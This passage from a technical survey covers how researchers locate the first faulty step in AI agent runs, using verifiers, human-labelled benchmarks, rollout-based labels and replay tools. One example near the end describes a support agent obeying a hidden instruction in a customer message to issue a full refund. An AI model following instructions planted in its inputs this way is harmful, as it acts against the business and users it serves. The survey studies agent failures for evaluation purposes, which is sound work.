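This score measures how much of the task is complete, not whether the step is correct or how likely the run is to succeed. An agent that has completed three of four checklist items may have made the fourth impossible. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, Kim and colleagues found that scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. A flat curve is a useful sign that something is wrong, but it has no drop to show where. The checklist can also be wrong. If it includes a filter that the website doesn't offer, every later score is lower because the agent can't complete that item.

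Xi and colleagues instead train one model, M, to predict both value, which they call *promise*, and progress. Let Qₜ be the agent's chance of success once it has chosen action t. If the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, the chance just before action t equals the chance that action t − 1 left behind, so the advantage of action t is

Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁.

Their loss penalises errors in the level and in the change:

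L = ½ (Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²,

where Q̂ₜ is the training target and β is 1 in their experiments.

They compute the targets by temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning that corrects each estimate with the estimates that follow it, so that nobody has to re-run the agent from every step. The residual δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁ measures how far the score moved at step t, with r as the reward. A weighted sum of the residuals from step t onwards gives the estimated advantage, and adding the previous score gives the target:

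Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … and Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Mₜ₋₁.

The final step's target is the outcome. For the other steps, with γ = 1, the formula reduces to Q̂ₜ = Mₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, which is the current score plus the later movements, each multiplied by λ once for every step it comes after t.

Suppose M scores the first two steps of a three-step run at 0.5 and 0.6, and the run fails. The score changes by +0.1 at step 2 and by −0.6 at the end. With λ = 0.95, the value Xi and colleagues used, the target is 0.6 − 0.57 = 0.03 for step 2 and 0.5 + 0.095 − 0.54, or about 0.05, for step 1. A failed run therefore pushes the scores of all its steps towards zero, whichever step was at fault. The model can learn to tell faulty steps from sound ones only from differences between runs. Xi and colleagues collect 16 runs per task. Sound early steps also appear in runs that succeed, which pushes their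 scores back up.

Removing the progress term lowered success rates in tests on a simulated shop, a grid world and a crafting game, where the scores guided the agent's choice of actions or runs. These runs were capped at 6 or 20 rounds. In a run of the length common in coding, the correction from the end would reach a step fifty steps earlier with a weight of only 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08, and would have to spread back through repeated training. Nobody has shown that drops in this model's scores coincide with errors.

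### Verifiers that look for themselves

All these models judge a step from the record, which may omit the evidence. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three general process reward models on data-analysis agents and found two kinds of misjudgement. The models missed *silent errors*, in which the code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads and saved the map. The saved map did not show the zone, but a verifier marked the step as correct. The models also gave low scores to *grounding errors*, such as asking for a column that a file does not have. The agent learns what the file contains from the resulting error message, and the runs that Qiu and colleagues examined for this test went on to reach the right answer.

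The verifier DataPRM works as a small agent. For each step, it receives the run so far, the new step with its output, and its own earlier verdicts. It writes code, runs it on the agent's data files and reads the result, repeating this as often as needed. It can also query documents and images through separate tools. It ends with a short explanation and a score of 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for an error the agent can correct from the feedback, and 0 for an error it cannot recover from. A score of 0 is partly a forecast of whether the agent will recover, so the scale mixes correctness with value.

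On DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions, a version of DataPRM that only reasoned in text reached 38.9% accuracy when it picked the best of 16 runs. Letting it execute code in the environment raised this to 39.8%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.9%. Letting it write several rounds of code without access to the environment gave no gain over text alone. These differences are small and come from choosing among runs, so they are only weak evidence of how much inspection would help locate an error. With inspection, DataPRM took about 25 seconds per sample, compared with 15 for GenPRM, though parallel execution cut DataPRM's time to 3.3 seconds.

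### Turning scores into a step

Given a sequence of scores p₁, p₂, …, there are a few ways to name a step:

- A threshold rule takes the first score below a cut-off θ: t̂ = min { t : pₜ < θ }.
- A largest-fall rule takes the step where the score dropped most: t̂ = argmaxₜ (pₜ₋₁ − pₜ).
- A direct statement needs no scores, because the model reads the run and gives the number of the step or answers that there is no error.

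The threshold rule suits correctness scores because 0.5 means the same thing at every step. With value scores, it flags the first step of any hard task and misses an error that lowers an easy task's score from 0.95 to 0.60.

The largest-fall rule suits value scores, and with exact values it finds the decisive step as Shen and colleagues define it. It selects a step in every run, including successful ones, so it needs a separate test of whether anything went wrong. It is also sensitive to noise. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the largest accidental fall among fifty is typically about 0.3. The rule would therefore often miss a real fall of 0.25, like the one at step 4 in the lost-orders example.

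Comparing by ratio, as GenPRM's labels do, treats a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 the same as one from 0.05 to 0.02. This helps in finding a poor choice made late in a run that was already going badly, but the second fall hardly matters when deciding where to restart. Kim and colleagues use a looser rule while the agent works: whenever a proposed action scores lower than the previous step, the agent revises it using the verifier's feedback. With their larger verifier, this raised the number of solved tasks from 39 to 46 out of 165. Under this rule, any dip triggers a revision, including dips from ordinary exploration. That is acceptable when a revision takes one more call to the model, but much less so when the agent would discard forty steps.

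Whether a score is computed before or after a step's output can shift the predicted location of the error by one step. Shen and colleagues' V(hₜ) includes the output of step t, whereas Xi and colleagues' M scores an action before its output arrives. If an agent runs a destructive command whose effect appears only in the output, V falls at that step, but M may not fall until the next one. A user who returned to the step where M fell would restore the state after the damage.

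A model that names the first wrong step directly needs no cut-off and can compare steps with one another. Rahman and colleagues set up the task this way on their Traverse benchmark, with "no error" as a permitted answer. Scout's answer is the first step it labels incorrect. However, a step number doesn't show how close the runner-up was, and the user has no cut-off to adjust if false alarms are a serious problem.

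### Scoring during the run and afterwards

SWE-Shepherd and Web-Shepherd score an action before the agent executes it, which is the only time a score can prevent an irreversible action. Kim and colleagues give the example of booking non-refundable flights, where an agent can't make eight attempts and keep the best one. But the verifier then has to predict what the action will do. Mispredicting effects was one of Web-Shepherd's most frequent errors. For example, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have brought the wanted information into view.

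DataPRM scores a step after its output has arrived, using only the run up to that point. But its released form expects a finished run, and re-executes all the agent's earlier code to rebuild the workspace before it checks a step. Without rebuilding, a verifier that judged step 5 from the final files might find a file that step 30 had overwritten. *AdaPRA* (2026), a study of supervising data-science agents, had to make five changes to use DataPRM during a run. Its agents could spend hours training models in a single attempt, which ruled out re-execution, so DataPRM's code instead ran in a separate writable directory linked to the live workspace.

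Scout and the judges that Rahman and colleagues tested read the whole run before judging any step, so they can reason backwards from a failing test, a reverted edit or a wrong answer to its cause. But the Traverse labels depend on what the agent knew at the time, so a verifier has to use the later evidence to find the error and then ignore it when deciding whether a step was reasonable. In the discount-code example, the failing test at step 7 may lead a verifier to blame step 3, where the agent adopted its theory, instead of the labelled step 5.

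A live verifier can't make that mistake, but it may detect a fault only when the symptoms appear, and it has to act on each score before the later ones are available.

### The effect of length

A live verifier that stops the agent at its first flag has to get past every correct step without a false alarm before it reaches the error. Suppose it wrongly flags a correct step with probability a, flags an incorrect step with probability r (its recall), and makes these mistakes independently. If the first error is at step m, the chance that the first flag lands on it is

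(1 − a)^(m−1) · r.

With a = 0.02 and r = 0.7, the possible results are:

| Error at step | A false alarm comes first | The first flag is on the error | The verifier passes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The verifier judges single steps equally well in every row. At step 50, perfect recall would raise the 0.26 only to 0.37, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per step would raise it to 0.55. Keeping the chance of a false alarm before step 50 below 10% would require a rate of about 0.2% per step.

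The best cut-off therefore depends on how late in a run errors tend to occur. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers a to 0.005 and r to 0.5. The chance of a hit falls from 0.58 to 0.48 for an error at step 10, but rises from 0.26 to 0.39 for an error at step 50. The stricter cut-off is better for errors at step 24 or later, so a cut-off tuned on short runs will be too loose for long ones.

Independence between steps is the weakest assumption here. A verifier that misunderstands a task will probably raise several false alarms in the same run and none in others. If it flagged 10% of correct steps in a fifth of runs and none elsewhere, its average false-alarm rate would still be 2%, but the chance of a hit for an error at step 50 would be 0.56 instead of 0.26. Wrong steps also cluster. In the coding runs of Rahman and colleagues, 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong one were also wrong, so a verifier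 that misses the first error often gets another chance at the next step. If a first flag that comes one step late counted as a hit, the chance of a hit for an error at step 10 would rise from 0.58 to about 0.66.

Run length matters less when steps are scored after the run ends, because the lowest-scoring step can be picked instead of the first one flagged. Suppose the scores of correct steps and of errors follow normal distributions with equal spread, and some cut-off flags 2% of correct steps (a = 0.02) and 70% of errors (r = 0.7). If a finished run of 50 steps contains one error, the error gets the lowest score about 62% of the time. With the same scores, picking the first flagged step finds an error at step 50 only 26% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the error leads to further wrong steps, because any of them may score lower than the first error.

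## Step labels from people and models who read the run

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people or language models read finished runs and mark where each run went wrong. Readers don't need the agent or its environment, so they can label any saved run. But two careful readers often mark different steps.

### How people label a run

Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently read every run for Traverse. Each recorded the number of the first mistaken step, or −1 if there was none. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that stayed unresolved. For the scientific data-analysis runs, the annotators' screen showed the run beside the correct answer, the agent's answer and a language model's suggestions. The team instructed them to check each step themselves and not to rely on the suggestions.

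*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) marks root-cause steps in 1,140 failed runs, 685 of them from a travel-planning benchmark. The runs average 156 recorded steps, far more than Traverse's. The readers were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who first practised on 100 runs. Each reader saw the task, the whole record and the benchmark's verdict, then named the agent at fault and the root-cause step and justified the choice in writing. A language model summarised each part of the run for the readers without suggesting a cause. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements. A last check of all 1,200 candidate runs removed 60 that had unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or too little support.

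In LongRCA Bench, the root-cause step is the earliest step that introduced an error that was relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end of the run. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out faithfully, the label goes on the instruction.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Its annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 7, the TraceElephant label is step 7, because the run could still have recovered until then. The LongRCA Bench label would be step 5.

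TraceElephant had three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. They first labeled the runs separately and noted whether they were confident in each label. They then discussed every run that anyone had marked as uncertain until all three agreed, without taking majority votes. Finally, each annotator reviewed the others' labels on a subset of the runs. Only this review could catch a mistake that an annotator had been confident about.

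Readers can also judge only what the record contains. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, so an agent that seems to ignore a result may never have received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that this gap makes at least 21% of the dataset's 184 failures impossible to attribute reliably. Traverse has a similar gap in its runs from OpenHands, a coding scaffold that does not expose the agent's thoughts, so readers can't see a bad conclusion until the agent acts on it.

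### Three-way labels and error propagation

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had people label every agent step, not just the first mistake. The 1,000 runs come from five models that each attempted 200 tasks, and they contain 8,509 labelled steps. Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1 if the step is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes finding and fixing an earlier error;
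- 0 if the step is reasonable but has little effect, such as a redundant summary;
- −1 if the step is factually wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence.

Annotators can label exploratory steps neutral, but a step that repeats a failed action without a real change of approach gets −1. They used the neutral label on between 2.6% and 10.2% of steps, depending on the source of the task and whether the run succeeded.

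They also followed an *error-propagation rule*, similar to the one Yang and colleagues use for mathematics. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to a subtask it doesn't affect. In the calendar example, steps 4 to 20 would all get −1, whereas Traverse's annotators would count most of them as correct.

This choice changes the data a lot. In AgentProcessBench, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs are incorrect, depending on the source. In Scout's training data, coding runs with a mistake contain fewer than three incorrect steps on average. The tasks differ too, so the rule accounts for only part of the gap. Still, models trained on the two sets of labels would learn to score the steps after an error very differently.

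Propagation makes labels more consistent, because annotators don't have to decide whether a sensible step built on a false premise is "correct". But they must decide which later steps depend on the mistake, which can be just as hard. The rule also encourages judging steps in hindsight. Fan and colleagues' prompt for language-model judges forbids using later information, but it lets them label a false statement neutral if nothing later relies on it, which they can only know by reading on.

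To test the rule, they had language models score steps with and without it, then used the scores to help pick one of eight attempts at each task from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as the judge, the chosen attempts succeeded 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% without it. The success rates with and without the rule were 58.5% and 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 49.1% and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the differences would be seven more successes with the rule, three more and two fewer. Only the largest difference is much evidence that the rule has an effect, and it concerns choosing between attempts, not finding the faulty step.

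### When models do the reading

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relied mostly on models for its step labels. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history up to one decision, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. For some cases, no person or model had to read the run. Instead, an agent followed a reference solution up to a certain step and then proposed its own next action, which became the wrong action if its tool or main arguments differed from the reference.

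For the other cases, agents worked through whole tasks and the team kept only the failed runs. A language model received each run with a reference solution or a list of milestones, named the first incorrect step and wrote a corrected action. In separate calls, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on whether the corrected action was strictly better than the original. The team kept cases with three votes in favour, discarded cases with none, and had people check some of the split votes. In a random sample of 100 cases that the models had checked, people agreed with the models on 96.

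That 96% is high, but it doesn't show that the labeled step was the first error. Suppose an agent makes one mistake at step 4 and another at step 7, and the annotating model names step 7. The model's correction at step 7 is still better than the agent's action, so the case would pass all three votes with the wrong label. This doesn't matter for ToolPRMBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two actions, but anyone who reused the step numbers as first-error labels would need to check them separately.

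AgentProcessBench compares people and models more directly. Its final human labels matched those of three strong language models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

### What the agreement figures mean

The five benchmarks report agreement in different ways:

| Benchmark | Broader question | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Traverse | κ = 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake | κ = 0.73 on which step is the first |
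| AgentProcessBench | not reported | 89.1% of all steps, κ = 0.767 |
| LongRCA Bench | 66.1% on the responsible role | 40.3% on the exact step, 50.3% within five steps |
| TraceElephant | α = 0.72 on the responsible agent | α = 0.64 on the decisive step |
| ToolPRMBench | 96 of 100 on which action is better (people against models) | not reported |

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but can flatter the readers, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

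κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In AgentProcessBench, 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.767 imply a pₑ of about 53%. Readers who handed out the three labels at random, in the proportions the annotators used, would agree on about half of the steps.

*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction but works with any number of readers and with missing labels. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. In TraceElephant, alpha for the step labels was just below 0.667 before the annotators discussed them.

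Per-step agreement is also a poor measure of whether annotators place the first error at the same step. Suppose two annotators read a ten-step run, and one puts the first error at step 3 and the other at step 6. Under the propagation rule, each labels every step from their chosen error onward as −1. They agree on steps 1, 2 and 6 to 10, which is 70% of the run, even though they chose different first errors. The 89.1% for AgentProcessBench is per-step agreement, so it is not the rate at which annotators found the same first error.

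Readers tend to agree less on the step than on the run or the agent because they must agree that something went wrong, what it was, and which entry in the record marks its beginning. In one LongRCA Bench run, a travel-planning agent mistook nightly hotel prices for the total price of a two-night stay. It recorded several hotels this way in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77. The label is step 73, but the hotel in the final plan is at step 74. A reader who traced the wrong total back from the plan would arrive at step 74 and count as disagreeing with the label, despite finding the same mistake.

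Such near misses account for only a small part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels on 294 LongRCA Bench runs that had more than one reader. The labels matched exactly in 40.3% of pairs, were one to five steps apart in 10.0%, six to twenty apart in 11.6%, and more than twenty apart in 38.1%. When two readers disagreed, their labels were usually so far apart that they must have blamed different events.

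Agreement is much higher in Traverse, with a kappa of 0.73. Rahman and colleagues don't specify whether that figure covers all runs or only those in which both annotators found a mistake. By a rough calculation, in either case, two annotators who both found a mistake chose the same step about 75% to 80% of the time. Traverse's runs are shorter, and its annotators didn't have to name a step in every failure.

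### The ceiling for a localizer

If some of the labels are wrong, even a perfect localizer can't score 100%. The rate at which two readers agree gives a rough idea of the limit. If each reader independently finds the true step with probability q, and two readers who are wrong almost never pick the same wrong step, they agree at a rate of about q². The 40.3% agreement in LongRCA Bench gives a q of about 0.63, and the 75% to 80% in Traverse gives a q of 0.87 to 0.89.

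Against labels from a single reader, a perfect localizer would therefore score about 63% on LongRCA Bench and nearly 90% on Traverse. A localizer as good as one of the human readers would score only 40% on LongRCA Bench. In both benchmarks, experts or a third annotator settled disagreements, which should raise the maximum score, but nobody has measured by how much. In LongRCA Bench's main annotation round, only 294 of 1,041 runs had more than one complete submission. For the rest, the final reviewers could not find errors by comparing labels.

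The model assumes a true step exists. If two steps are equally defensible, a localizer that picks the one the label doesn't name loses a point without making a mistake. The model also assumes readers err independently. If they share a bias, they will agree on wrong answers, and q will look higher than it is.

Noisy labels can still rank methods correctly. For the 294 runs with several human labels, Zhang and colleagues redrew the reference labels from those labels 10,000 times, and the same localization method came first every time. That method had a large lead, though, and labels this noisy would be much less useful for separating two methods a few points apart.

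### How reading biases the labels

Most of these readers knew how the run ended or what the right answer was. Readers need this knowledge to label a root cause, which is by definition the cause of a known failure. When they label the first error, however, knowing the answer may make them see a reasonable early guess as careless and mark it as an error, which would tend to move labels earlier. None of the five studies hid the outcome from some readers to measure this effect.

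The closest thing to such a test looked at a different influence, labels suggested by language models. The annotators for AgentProcessBench could see labels from three models, because the harder tasks had proved ambiguous in pilot studies. Fan and colleagues later had a separate group label 100 of the runs without those suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, while the two original annotators had agreed with each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues concluded that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias.

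The result is consistent with that conclusion, but also with some bias. The original annotators saw the same suggestions, which could have led them to make the same mistakes. If chance agreement was the same as before, 84.06% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66 instead of 0.767. The final labels differed from each model's on more than a quarter of the steps, which is better evidence of independence because it means the annotators often overruled the suggestions.

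Readers may also be drawn to edits and error messages, which are easier to notice than the agent's failure to open a file. Traverse's definition partly reflects this preference because it excludes passive reads, which made up most of Shen and colleagues' decisive steps.

There is some evidence that Traverse's annotators did not simply mark the first failed command. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the marked mistakes into families. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes. Two model judges agreed only moderately on the family (κ = 0.66), but the gap is large enough that some misclassification wouldn't erase it. The evidence from TraceElephant is less clear. About half of the blame falls on agents that interact with the outside world, for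 example by browsing the web or editing code. Chen and colleagues suggest that such work fails more often because websites and files are unpredictable. But it also leaves the clearest traces, so its mistakes may just be easier to spot, and the labels alone can't separate the two explanations.

Labels also depend on whether annotators can answer that no single step caused the failure. Traverse's annotators left many failed runs without a first mistake. LongRCA Bench removed only 5% of candidate runs, for ambiguity or other defects, and gives every remaining run a root-cause step. The tasks and definitions differ, but it is hard to believe that gradual failures are common in one collection and almost absent from the other. A reader who has to choose among five weak decisions will pick one, and the next reader may pick another, which probably contributes to the pairs of labels more than twenty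 steps apart. Adding the answer "failed, but no single step" would avoid this problem.

### What the labels cost

None of the five studies reports hours worked or money spent. Fan and colleagues mention only that they paid above local rates for professional technical work. As a rough estimate, if a person needs 15 seconds per step and earns $30 an hour, labeling a run of 156 steps takes 39 minutes and costs about $20. If a model reads 500 tokens (word pieces) per step at $2 per million, the same run costs about 16 cents, or less than a dollar with three more models to check the label. Reading all 1,140 runs in LongRCA Bench once would take people about 740 hours and cost about $22,000, compared with about $700 for the four models. Steps that print long files would raise both costs.

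The definition of the label also affects how long labelling takes. Someone looking for the first error can, in principle, stop reading once they find it. Someone looking for a root cause has to read to the end to check that the agent never repaired the mistake. Half of the root-cause steps in LongRCA Bench come at least 48 steps before the end of the run. Labelling every step takes longer still, and a second reader doubles the total reading time.

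People cost more than models but label steps more reliably. In AgentProcessBench, the group of people who worked without suggestions matched the final labels on 84% of steps, compared with 67% to 72% for the models. This comparison favours people somewhat, since people also wrote the final labels. It also doesn't show whether a verifier learns more from a few good labels than from many cheap ones, which depends on training.

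In most of the projects, models proposed labels or summarised long runs, and people made the final decision. This saves hours of reading, but it exposes all the readers to the same errors. If a summary skips the faulty step, every reader is less likely to find it, and the problem will not show up in the agreement figures.

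## Step labels from re-running the agent

Researchers can label a step by restoring the state after it, letting the agent continue several times and counting the successes. Nobody has to judge the transcript, which avoids disagreements between readers. But the method requires a working copy of the environment and a way to test whether the agent succeeded. The label also measures the agent's chance of success after the step, which doesn't always match whether the step was right.

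### Completions from a prefix

The method comes from mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) set out to train step verifiers for the GSM8K and MATH problems without human labels. A language model called the *completer* receives a problem and the first t steps of a solution, and writes the rest k times. Each of these continuations is a *rollout*. A program compares the final answers with the known answer, and the step's score is the share that match:

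cₜ = (correct rollouts from step t) / k.

A *hard label* marks the step correct if cₜ is above 0. One success is enough because, in a logical argument, a right answer should not follow from a prefix that contains an error. A *soft label* is cₜ itself. In a small comparison in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels.

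Hard labels give a step the same positive label whether one of its eight rollouts succeeds or all eight do. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with a positive label but very few successful rollouts act like wrong steps mislabeled as correct, and that they harm training. Often such a step contains a mistake that the completer corrected later in the rollout.

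### Binary search for the first error

Sampling from every prefix takes a lot of compute, and a verifier can learn from labels that stop at the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* therefore introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first error by binary search. It samples rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If at least one succeeds, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is very likely in the first half. The algorithm repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

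Suppose a failed run has 32 steps and the first error is at step 21. Some rollouts succeed from every prefix up to step 20, and none succeeds from any later one. The search makes five probes:

| Rollouts start after step | Result | Steps that may hold the error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | some succeed | 17 to 32 |
| 24 | none succeeds | 17 to 24 |
| 20 | some succeed | 21 to 24 |
| 22 | none succeeds | 21 and 22 |
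| 21 | none succeeds | 21 |

With 8 rollouts per probe, as in OmegaPRM, the binary search takes 40 rollouts, while probing all 31 prefixes before the end would take 248. For a run of M steps with k rollouts per probe, the search needs about k log₂ M rollouts and probing every prefix needs about kM. If every rollout stops at step 32, the search takes 456 agent steps, about as many as 14 full runs, and probing every prefix takes 3,968, or 124 full runs.

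Binary search works only if a run that can no longer succeed stays that way. This holds when an exact prefix value is 0, because V(hₜ) is the average of V(hₜ₊₁) over everything that could happen next, and an average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if they are all 0. It does not hold for small values, since an agent can fall to 0.05 and climb back to 0.50. The search also fails on tasks that the agent never solves, because no re-run succeeds and the search marks step 1 as the first error. OmegaPRM's developers removed questions that were too hard or too easy for their model.

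With the same amount of computing, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the exhaustive method's 200,000. OmegaPRM cuts each solution into about 16 pieces, so binary search alone should reduce the computing by a factor of about four. The rest of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts, since the algorithm keeps every rollout in a tree and can search any that failed. It prefers failures that start from a prefix with a high success rate, because these contain a mistake that the model usually avoids.

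### How many rollouts a label needs

If the true success rate from a prefix is p, the rate measured over K rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). A search that stops when no rollout succeeds can also stop at a prefix that could still succeed, because all K rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ.

| True success rate | Standard error, 8 rollouts | Standard error, 32 rollouts | All 8 fail | All 32 fail |
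|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.4% | almost never |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 66% | 19% |

Eight rollouts are too few to measure how much an ordinary step lowers the success rate. If a mistake lowers the rate from 0.50 to 0.30, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.24 with 8 rollouts each from before and after the step, which is larger than the 0.20 drop. With 32 rollouts each, the standard error is 0.12.

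In the 32-step example, the search goes wrong if the probe after step 16 or the one after step 20 finds no success. If the agent's success rate is 0.20 at both points, this happens 31% of the time with 8 rollouts per probe and about 0.2% with 32. The mistake always moves the answer earlier, because the search discards the later half and never returns to it.

Running more rollouts from prefixes after the error can move the answer later. If the agent still recovers 5% of the time, 8 rollouts will probably all fail, while 32 will probably include at least one success. The meaning of "irrecoverable" therefore depends on the number of rollouts. A fixed threshold above zero, like the 0.15 that Shen and colleagues use for the point of no return, makes the definition less sensitive to that number. They wanted whole curves, not just one step, and needed 331 continuations per run on average.

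### Searching an agent's runs

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, applied the search to agents that solve mathematics, science and coding problems with tools such as a code interpreter. Their method, ELPO, is part of a training procedure, so it has to use little compute. The agent gets 16 attempts per question, including those used by the search. The agent makes full attempts until up to three have failed. ELPO then searches the failure in which the model's uncertainty rose most between its first response and its responses to tool output. At each probe it draws one to three continuations, with more where the model is less certain.

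With only three continuations per prefix, the search will often blame a step that comes too early. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time from a given prefix, all three continuations fail 34% of the time, and a single continuation fails 70% of the time.

Liang and colleagues tested ELPO's search on failed attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. As a reference, they located the first irrecoverable step by sampling repeatedly from the same agent. ELPO found that step in 66.8% of cases, compared with 47.4% for choosing the step where the model was least certain after a tool call and 32.6% for a random choice. The random score implies that these runs had only about three candidate steps, so the result is weak evidence about coding runs with sixty. Because the reference came from the same agent and the same kind of test, the 66.8% measures how much accuracy is lost by using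 a small sample, not how often a human reader would agree.

The labels helped training somewhat. With the search, the trained agent succeeded in 48.1% of its attempts at AIME 2024 problems and 31.1% at AIME 2025 problems, compared with 45.8% and 29.1% without it. Liang and colleagues published the work at ACL 2026, a peer-reviewed conference on language processing.

Steps can also be labeled without restoring states. Choudhury let an agent play each task in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, many times from the beginning. He grouped the runs that passed through the same history and action, and used their average discounted reward as the label. This works in a game with short commands, where different runs often begin alike. Two coding runs rarely match word for word beyond the first few steps, so most groups would contain a single run and the label would be that run's outcome.

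### Correcting failed runs and breaking successful ones

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of more than 2,000 labelled failures from six systems of cooperating agents. They deliberately changed a step and re-ran what followed, in two directions.

For each failed run, a language model called the analyser receives the whole run, the error messages and the correct solution. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction meant to fix the mistake in that step without giving away the solution. The system then re-runs everything after the corrected step. The earliest step whose correction leads to success gets the label, following the Who&When definition of a root cause.

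This procedure can label a correct step as the error. The later steps vary between re-runs, so a re-run may succeed by luck. Suppose the real error is at step 10, the agents succeed in 40% of continuations from any earlier point, and corrections to steps 1 to 9 make no difference. The chance that at least one of those nine re-runs succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁹, or about 99%, so the label would almost always be too early. Re-running each step with its original action as well would show how much of the success was luck, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. The analyser also knows the solution, so a hint in its correction at step 2 can rescue a run whose mistake came at step 10.

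AgenTracer takes a successful run, replaces one randomly chosen action with a corrupted version, and re-runs the rest. If the run fails, the corrupted step is labeled as the error. The program records where it inserted the error, so nobody has to search for it. The earlier steps come from a run that succeeded, so none of them can have made failure inevitable. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the error known "by construction".

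The step number is certain, but it is less certain that the fault caused the failure. Suppose that, in re-runs from that point, the agents would succeed 70% of the time without the fault and 40% with it. Failures rise from 30% to 60%, so about half of the failures that carry this label would have happened anyway. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) relays another objection, from the team behind Who&When Pro, a newer dataset of 12,326 injected errors. The team argues that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the fault may differ from those in the successful original. The objection comes without a figure for how often this happens. Who&When Pro replays the recorded steps before it inserts an error.

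Injected faults probably also differ from natural ones:

- A natural mistake tends to occur where the task is hard or misleading for the agent, while AgenTracer picks the step at random.
- A natural mistake usually fits the agent's earlier reasoning. A corrupted action may contradict it, and a verifier could learn to spot the contradiction.
- Only faults that the agents fail to repair enter the dataset, which favours blatant or destructive ones.
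- Every injected fault is in a task that the system had already solved, so the hardest tasks are missing.

### Redrawing one step

AgenTracer has to invent a better or worse action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by letting the same agent choose again. The tool keeps the steps before step k as recorded, asks the agent for a new action at step k and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded result. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the history or switch to a different model from step k onwards.

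In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the decision often changes the result, but resampling the step that issues the refund seldom does, because the agent has already decided by then.

Redrawing an early, harmless step also changes the result, because it gives the agent another chance at the later decision. Every step before the fatal one therefore appears to have an effect. To address this, Shah chooses the latest step for which redrawing still makes a measurable difference, which he calls the *point of commitment*. For a failed run, the success rate after redrawing step k is V(hₖ₋₁), the prefix value before that step, so his rule selects the last step the agent took while it still had a measurable chance of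 success. In the discount-code example, that is step 6 or step 7, depending on the number of rollouts, whereas the largest drop in prefix value came at step 3.

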